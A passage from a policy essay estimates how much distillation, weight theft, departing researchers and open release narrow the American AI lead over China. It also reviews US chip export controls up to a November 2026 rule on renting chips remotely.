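This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, the same gap that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives for China's best models. The agreement is weaker than it looks because both numbers in the calculation are uncertain, and changing either would break it. If the compute advantage is only 7 to 1 or 10 to 1, the formula leaves 2.5 or 4.5 months, respectively, for distillation to explain. If the best American labs have unreleased models that add two months to the true gap, as ChinaTalk supposes, even a 16 to 1 advantage leaves only 4.5 months for distillation to explain.

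The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin too. ChinaTalk calls it scarce and cites, for example, DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its large R1 model into much smaller ones. DeepSeek had the large model's complete reasoning and as many examples as it wanted, and the small models started far behind. A Chinese lab that distils Claude sees less of the reasoning and starts with a model already close to Claude's level, so it may gain much less. It is also hard to convert a higher score on a mathematics test into months at the frontier.

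A policy paper from the same institute, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), uses different numbers. It puts the compute advantage at about 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months, and says that stopping distillation could add roughly seven more. That would make the lead about 15 months without distillation, compared with 11 under the formula. The paper attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", so the figure is not independent of the companies that want action against distillation.

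Their best case fits the formula better. They argue that tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100:1 and extend the lead beyond two years. Under the formula, raising the advantage from 10:1 to 100:1 adds about 11 months, which extends the lead from 15 months to about 26.

It also matters whether distillation removes a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the lead. The estimate that it removes 6.5 months out of 13 is compatible with both. With a compute advantage of 100 to 1, the formula gives a lead of nearly 22 months. Subtracting 6.5 months leaves about 15, which is within the range of Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, while halving the lead leaves about 11, just below that range. A fixed share is plausible, because a longer lead would give the rival's model a better model to learn from.

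Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap "could almost double" from its present three to six months. He appears to be the same Khan who co-wrote the institute's policy paper, so his estimate adds little independent support. Beren disagrees with all these figures but offers none of his own in months. He calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress and doubts that Chinese labs would suffer greatly without it, since they could get data in other ways. Because the calibration is weak, 6.5 months is better treated as a high estimate for distillation alone than as a central one.

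### Other advantages of following

Other factors may explain why the measured lead is smaller than predicted, because a follower can save time and money without querying an American model. ChinaTalk prefers to call the whole advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

A leading lab has to try many ideas, most of which fail, but a follower can often see from the product which one worked and avoid repeating the failures. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs soon produced reasoning models of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives this example and an older one from biology. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little public information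 was available. Epoch AI suggests that just knowing something is possible leads others to work on it.

Followers also pay less for training materials. Frontier labs buy specialised data and *training environments*, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks where a model can practise. They pay a premium for the newest, and months later the sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, two labs are identical except that one waits and pays a tenth of the price. It gets the same training result and can spend the savings on something else.

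*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the compute needed to match a level of ability some model has already reached may fall about sixtyfold in a year. One commenter objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which took unusually large amounts of compute for their level of ability and so made later models look efficient by comparison. The commenter expected that leaving these models out would give a figure close to earlier, lower estimates.

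Chinese labs might also have narrowed the gap by using scarce chips more inventively, and DeepSeek did find important ways to save compute. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because American labs can adopt the same methods. It also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that labs with little compute have no special reason to discover efficient methods sooner than labs that can run many more experiments. Still, a Chinese invention helps to close the gap until American labs adopt it.

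ChinaTalk adds these savings to the 6.5 months for distillation and concludes that followers gain slightly more than 6.5 months in total. It would be at least as reasonable to count the savings as part of the 6.5 months, because the institute's 13-month prediction leaves room for only about 6.5 months of help from all sources combined. Distillation alone would then save less than 6.5 months.

Closing accounts leaves most of these advantages in place. A company that sells a model shows its competitors what is possible, and the more widely it sells, the more chances they have to collect the model's answers. Market dominance can therefore weaken a company's capability lead even while it funds the research behind that lead. Still, imitation can only bring Chinese labs close to the American frontier, and they would need discoveries of their own to pass it.

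### Hiding the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer. This text is especially useful for distillation because it shows the model being trained how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. The Jamestown Foundation found that the Chinese researchers it studied wanted this reasoning text most.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. They also run programs that look for signs of distillation. Both have moved to close a gap, discovered in August 2026, through which Chinese firms could still obtain the reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them, which makes failed attempts expensive. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fudan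 University.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic's measures may cost it about 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, so they are unlikely to be just a gesture.

Both results come from the companies themselves. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects, so a campaign that became better hidden would look like one that had stopped. The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut is also large. The five firms in the September disclosure had been collecting about 36 million messages a month. If the cut applied evenly to messages, 90% would leave 3.6 million a month, enough to equal the total from February in less than five months. At 99%, the firms would collect 360,000 a month and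 need almost four years to reach that total.

ChinaTalk gives further reasons for doubt. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Grey-market sellers in China resell access to Claude, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from answers and short summaries, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

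Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, but less well for software, because the model has to show the customer its code and much of what it does along the way, and a rival can check the code by running it. Chinese firms seem to have distilled coding more than any other skill. Coding is also among the skills that matter most for security, because a model that programs well can help to build attack software and develop its own successor.

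*AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours government intervention, concludes that the companies' defences are necessary but insufficient. Better defences can deny Chinese labs the next American model's answers, but CNAS (2026), another think tank, points out that Chinese developers keep whatever they have already gained from earlier models. MiniMax, for instance, claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

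By late November 2026 there were some signs that the measures were having an effect. DeepSeek was struggling with the loss of American models' reasoning, according to a report in The Information that Tom's Hardware cites. If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation and the defences hold, the gap should grow from six or seven months towards a year or more as Chinese labs release models trained without this data. If Beren is right, the gap should change little. The result will be hard to interpret because the American government also tightened its chip rules that autumn. The White House had already said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with both distilled data and banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*.

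## Theft, departing staff and open release

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival the complete model immediately, whereas distillation takes months and copies only some of the model's skills, imperfectly. A state that was two years behind could catch up within a day. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight, and argues that nobody can rely on it until the companies improve their security.

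### What a thief gains

The companies' defences against distillation do nothing against theft. A thief doesn't need an account and can read all the reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic hide from customers. The thief can also take an unreleased model, and so may have better AI than the company's customers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) adds that a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

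A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that running a stolen model is "not that difficult", but that using it to build the next one is much harder, because the developer has adapted the model to different machines. China could also run far fewer copies than the United States. A few copies might be enough to search a power company's software for flaws, but not to put AI into every factory and army unit.

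A stolen model also becomes outdated. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and steals today's best model. If the theft doesn't speed up its own research, the rival will be three months behind after three months. After seven months, its own models will match the stolen one, and it will be seven months behind again. Over that period the gap averages three and a half months instead of seven, and the rival would have to keep stealing to stay level.

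That calculation understates the harm to the victim, since the thief could train its own models on the stolen model's answers and reasoning. If the rival had been 24 months behind, the same theft would have stayed useful for two years. A longer lead therefore makes a model more valuable to steal, and a policy that lengthens the lead without improving security gives foreign intelligence services a stronger reason to try.

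### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal a company's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to state services with very large budgets. The scale they defined has five levels of security, with recommended measures for each.

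| Level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | leading state services, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | the most capable state services, when the target is a top priority |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how badly a state wants the model. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 5 as for a "priority target" of a state's hackers. If AI becomes as important to national power as Anthropic expects, the best American model will surely be such a target.

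The leading companies are well below that level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

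Anthropic has admitted much the same thing, which is better evidence than the leak because it is against the company's interest. Mehta writes that, in a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) includes security. Amodei explained in the ChinaTalk interview that ASL-3 is meant to stop strong thieves who do not work for a state, and only the two levels above it are meant to stop states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also cites RAND's judgement that protection against the top state services is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

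Anthropic told the Financial Times that the threat from states called for more investment and for cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reply, as reported by ProtoThema.

Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. These measures could slow research, so a company that fears its American competitors has a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

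Some of the work also takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, sets a target of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It lists 43 measures and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because companies must plan these furthest ahead. Anthropic's favourable scenario has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Even if the target is met and the scenario comes true, there may be a period when the lead is long but a determined state could still steal the weights.

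Amodei was more hopeful in early 2025. He thought the United States could achieve a lead of two years at most, and that keeping state thieves out for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible. American counterintelligence would help, and so would the models as they got better at cyber defence. Both kinds of help are plausible, but by the end of 2026 neither company had reached the level of security it would need.

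### Thefts on the public record

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The best-documented case concerns the designs of the machines that train models.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to prosecutors cited in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The number rose to more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese company, Rongshu, which offered him the job of chief technology officer. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned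 to build a version of Google's computing platform for China. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, announced that he had stolen the material to benefit the People's Republic of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reports that Chhabria found insufficient proof of this. In an earlier ruling, which Courthouse News quotes, he had called it "dubious" that Ding meant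 to help the Chinese state rather than to benefit himself from an opportunity it was offering.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

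Ding's case is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese state campaign, but good evidence about security inside the companies. A disorganised employee spent a year copying files from one of the world's richest technology companies. The files were much less immediately useful than model weights, because someone with designs for a supercomputer still has to obtain the chips, build the machine and train a model on it, which might take years.

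In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board, but not the public, because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, and saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI has since dismissed him and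 disputes his description of its security.

A claim published in April 2025 comes closer to the theft of a model. The consultancy Gladstone AI said it had learned from security officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. TIME's *Exclusive Report* does not name the company or the attackers, or specify what they took. Gladstone advises the American government on AI security, so it may well hear of incidents that others do not, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

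The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. A thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original untouched, and SecurityWeek points out that the owner might never know. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for over a year even though the company knew about it. Comparing public models wouldn't reveal a theft either, because an intelligence service with a stolen model would have good reason to keep it secret.

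Some indirect evidence suggests that China's commercial labs did not have Claude's weights in 2026. If Anthropic's disclosures are accurate, Chinese firms used tens of thousands of false accounts that year to collect Claude's answers, which they would hardly have needed to do if they already had the weights. The Chinese state could still have a copy that it does not share with them.

Research know-how is harder to protect than model weights. In a second report, RAND applied the five-level approach to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but its insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The OpenAI hacker found insights in a discussion forum. A rival that learns a method this way saves time and avoids failed experiments, but it still has to train a model, so it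 does not catch up immediately.

### Researchers who leave

People also take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, usually legally. In the study that Qian cites, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin stayed at American institutions between 2019 and 2025, a loss of about 2% a year.

The study is good evidence that Chinese researchers have not been leaving the United States in large numbers. According to Qian, they probably stay because Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay, and because a shortage of compute leaves researchers there less free to try out ideas. The chip shortage may therefore also protect the American lead by making Chinese labs less attractive places to work.

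The figure doesn't show how much knowledge has reached China, or whether the other 13 went there, moved to another country or left research. It also counts everyone equally, although someone who has run the training of a frontier model knows far more that a rival could use than most academics do. The sample excludes people who came to the United States after 2019 and students who went home before taking a job. Qian overstates the case in calling the flow of talent one-way, from China to the United States, since Qian also names two prominent returnees, Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. A single returnee can matter a great deal, as Moonshot made some of the best Chinese models of 2026.

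Keeping Chinese researchers out of American labs would probably hurt the lead more than help it. According to Qian's figures, they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. The New York Times noted in its article on the breach that American and Californian law also forbids OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality. Amodei, who favours strict controls on chips, told ChinaTalk that his first hope for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come and work in the United States.

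### The argument for giving models away

If capable states can steal closed models anyway, secrecy may mainly hurt everybody else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in July 2024 in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta released the weights of its largest Llama model. The part about rival states has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Closing American models will not keep them from China. Its spies are skilled, a model fits on a portable drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to stop such a theft.
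2. If all the leading models are closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries will have them, while start-ups, universities and small businesses go without.
3. Closed development also makes it less likely that the United States will lead at all, because fewer people can contribute.
4. The United States should therefore build a strong open ecosystem, and its leading companies should work closely with the government and its allies so that they benefit first from each advance.

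Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not rely on selling access to models for its income. Open release therefore cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, and it put pressure on competitors' prices.

The 2026 security ratings support much of the first premise, since they show that a state could probably steal a model. But Zuckerberg's argument holds only if a theft is nearly certain and will happen soon. Secrecy still has some value when the risk of theft is fairly high. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and has a 10% chance each month of stealing the newest model, which makes a theft within a year more likely than not. Keeping the weights closed would still delay the rival by about five months on average, while releasing them would give no delay. Five months may be worth having if defenders use the time to repair the flaws that the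 model can find.

Theft and open release also differ in who gets the model. A state that steals a model has good reason not to share it, whereas an open release is irreversible and makes the model available to every government at once, including those that could not have stolen it.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the risk of theft. He told ChinaTalk that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, and that neither would matter much for a weaker model. On this view, the risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights better, and a reason to release them only if better security is hopeless. RAND thought in 2024 that full protection was not yet possible, but it did not regard the problem as permanent.

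Zuckerberg's second premise has held up better. For example, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model after its July break-in because the American ones refused to help. The third premise has held up poorly, since American companies still led in 2026 with closed models. They might have led by more with open ones, but the measurements provide no evidence of that.

By the start of 2026, Meta was less committed to openness than it had been in the letter. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Some months earlier, Amodei had said that companies that start with open weights often stop when they need to earn money from their models.

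The best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so China would gain little from an American open model that was no better than Moonshot's or Zhipu's. But if an American company released the weights of a frontier model, China could close the whole gap of six or seven months between the two countries.

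## How chip companies' monopolies become export controls

A government that steals or downloads a model still needs advanced chips to run it, and only a few companies can make them. The United States and its allies can deny a rival state these chips by stopping the companies from supplying it. But most of the companies with this kind of dominance don't build frontier models.

### The chain of suppliers

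Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon discs, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only ASML sells these machines, which took almost two decades to go from an early prototype to use in mass-producing chips.

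In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The machines go to *foundries*, which make chips that other companies design. By common estimates, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Only Samsung and Intel also try to manufacture at that level. China's best foundry, SMIC, has to use older ASML machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. TSMC began mass-producing its "7-nanometre" generation in 2018, and a comparable SMIC chip appeared in a Huawei phone about five years later, in August 2023.

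An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate its production. The Chinese company CXMT planned to mass-produce a version called HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix did.

Nvidia designs processors and pays TSMC to make them. Many developers are used to its programming software, CUDA, which makes it hard to switch to other chips, but Nvidia's monopoly is still the weakest in the supply chain. AMD's MI325X chip has more rated computing power than Nvidia's H200, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Huawei does too, but its main difficulty is getting enough of them made.

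| Stage | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative | Lag or expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML | a prototype | working chips in 2028 to 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | SMIC | about five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | about four years, if on schedule |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Huawei | available now, but limited by manufacturing |

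The lags in fabrication and memory compare past or planned production dates, so they are only a rough guide to how long China will need to catch up. The stages also depend on each other. SMIC can hardly match TSMC at reasonable cost without something like ASML's machines, and Huawei can't sell chips in large numbers unless a foundry can make them.

### When a monopoly becomes a chokepoint

A monopolist normally wants to sell, so a monopoly alone doesn't keep a product from a hostile state. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments use a company's central position against their adversaries. Worldwide networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect")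 and cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

The state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, domestic institutions that can use that authority, and leaders who are willing to use it. One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT had no commercial reason to exclude Iran, but in 2012 it cut off Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

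ASML's history fits this account closely. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence expire in mid-2019. ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines both before and after that decision, so its monopoly alone cannot explain why China did not get one.

ASML sells older machines to China when governments allow it, and China provided more than a third of the company's revenue in 2024. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the more advanced of these older machines in September 2023, and around the end of that year it partly revoked a licence it had already granted.

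The United States also claims legal authority over foreign toolmakers. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that American law normally covers a foreign product only if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% for sanctioned destinations. But the *foreign direct product rule* covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts and never enter the country. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses such exports for the US Commerce Department, extended this claim of authority to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American integrated circuit. BIS told exporters to presume that every tool contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules affect almost every chipmaking tool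 in the world.

BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The Dutch government therefore still licenses ASML's sales, although it knows that Washington could try to withdraw the exemption. ASML also depends on the United States for parts, because its subsidiary Cymer develops and builds EUV light sources in San Diego.

Toolmakers have sometimes broken the rules to keep selling. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the American company Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegally exporting equipment worth about $126 million to a blacklisted Chinese company. It had sent the equipment through its Korean subsidiary without applying for licences. The penalty was the largest the law allowed.

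### Why a model developer has less power to refuse

A customer that ASML turns away has to wait years for a substitute, but a customer that Anthropic turns away can immediately switch to another American model or, failing that, a Chinese one.

An AI model is also easier to copy than a lithography machine. Chinese labs can distil a model by training their own on its outputs, but a chipmaker can't learn to build a lithography machine by using one. ASML keeps some hold over customers after a sale because its EUV machines need spare parts and visits from its engineers, while an AI developer has no such hold over anyone who obtains its leaked weights.

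A developer can briefly become a chokepoint when its model does something no other model can. Anthropic was arguably in this position with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Such a position probably lasts months, until a competitor releases a similar model, and ends sooner if someone steals the model.

Nvidia has competitors, but the leading ones are American and depend mainly on TSMC for their best chips. The US government can restrict all of them, and no foreign supplier can yet replace them. A government can therefore create a chokepoint even when no company has a monopoly, as long as it has authority over every adequate supplier.

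### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. The original rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which matched the AI computing speed of its best chip, the H100, but had slower connections.

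BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and relied on *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Chips need a licence if their TPP is 4,800 or more, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their *performance density* (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) sets out these limits. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling several small, powerful chips in place of a large one.

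The 2023 rule also effectively extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and it covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,368, or 15% of the H100's. The H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

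In December 2024, when BIS claimed new authority over foreign tools, it also restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 more companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen allies would have faced few restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo would have received no advanced chips, and most others would have faced limits.

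The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but a few days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration also changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, which stopped sales to China. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

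On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules accordingly on 13 January 2026 and began to consider applications case by case. The seller has to show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

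Within eight months, the administration went from blocking Nvidia's H20 chip to allowing a far better one. Its legal authority and Nvidia's market position had hardly changed, so the reversal came from a change in political will.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could often rent chips that they could not buy. Operators in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia bought Nvidia chips without a licence and sold their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded sellers that exports to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China also needed a licence (Tolomia, 2026), but the legality of renting from a foreign operator remained unclear.

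BIS announced a new interim rule on 15 November, which took effect on the 19th. Under its main test, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule covers companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

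Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved. With H100s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The new threshold is equivalent to 95 servers with eight chips each, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough to reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

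DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. At that rate, 758 chips would take about five months to complete the same training run. A Chinese firm could therefore do useful work below the threshold, but it could not compete with American companies that train models on tens of thousands of newer chips.

Splitting the chips between several sites does not avoid the limit if the sites share work as one system, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security then counts them together. A Chinese firm might still be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could use those chips to run a finished model for customers, but could hardly train a single large model across them.

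BIS says that its 2023 rule limits even this, because it already applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the total. BIS maintains that the rule always meant this and has told companies that broke it to report themselves. But BIS had said in earlier guidance on cloud computing that selling computing capacity was not an export, and Reuters describes the purchases by Singaporean companies as legal until the November rule.

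The duty to obtain a licence continues after the original sale. A data-centre operator needs one if it later starts renting too much computing power to a covered company, even if someone else imported the chips. Indirect use also counts, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that uses a data centre to train models for a Chinese company.

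Sellers must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. A seller who is aware of a high probability of prohibited use counts as knowing about it. If the operator refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. These checks give the American government a better view of who uses advanced chips around the world, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

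A separate part of the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries unusually high. A supplier doesn't need a licence to ship to a company there whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on each product, its quantity and the parties involved. Under a separate arrangement, the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies can receive chips without a licence.

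The exemption for American companies applies only to this licence requirement for the five countries. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia still falls under the 12,000,000 TPP test if it rents computing power to Chinese companies. The test does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a customer sees, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

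Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or specify exactly which prohibition the licence would lift, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind.

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have TSMC manufacture it. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, and BIS removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers from China and many other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that in most of these cases the designer now needs approved or authorised status. The change affects friendly countries too,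 and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, because they cannot qualify as authorised.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS itself supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore find that BIS can license chip exports but cannot regulate what a foreign operator does with chips it already owns.

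Political will was also uncertain. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally drafts such rules itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, inferred from this that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until that month, had lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose, arguing that American companies could help push back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. The Commerce Department will decide case by case which licences to grant, so much of the rule's effect depends on officials who, by McGuire's account, opposed it.

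## Whether chip controls have held China back

Export controls have left China short of advanced chips but have not cut it off from them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and get others from smugglers, but their biggest source has been chips rented in foreign data centres.

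### Signs of a shortage

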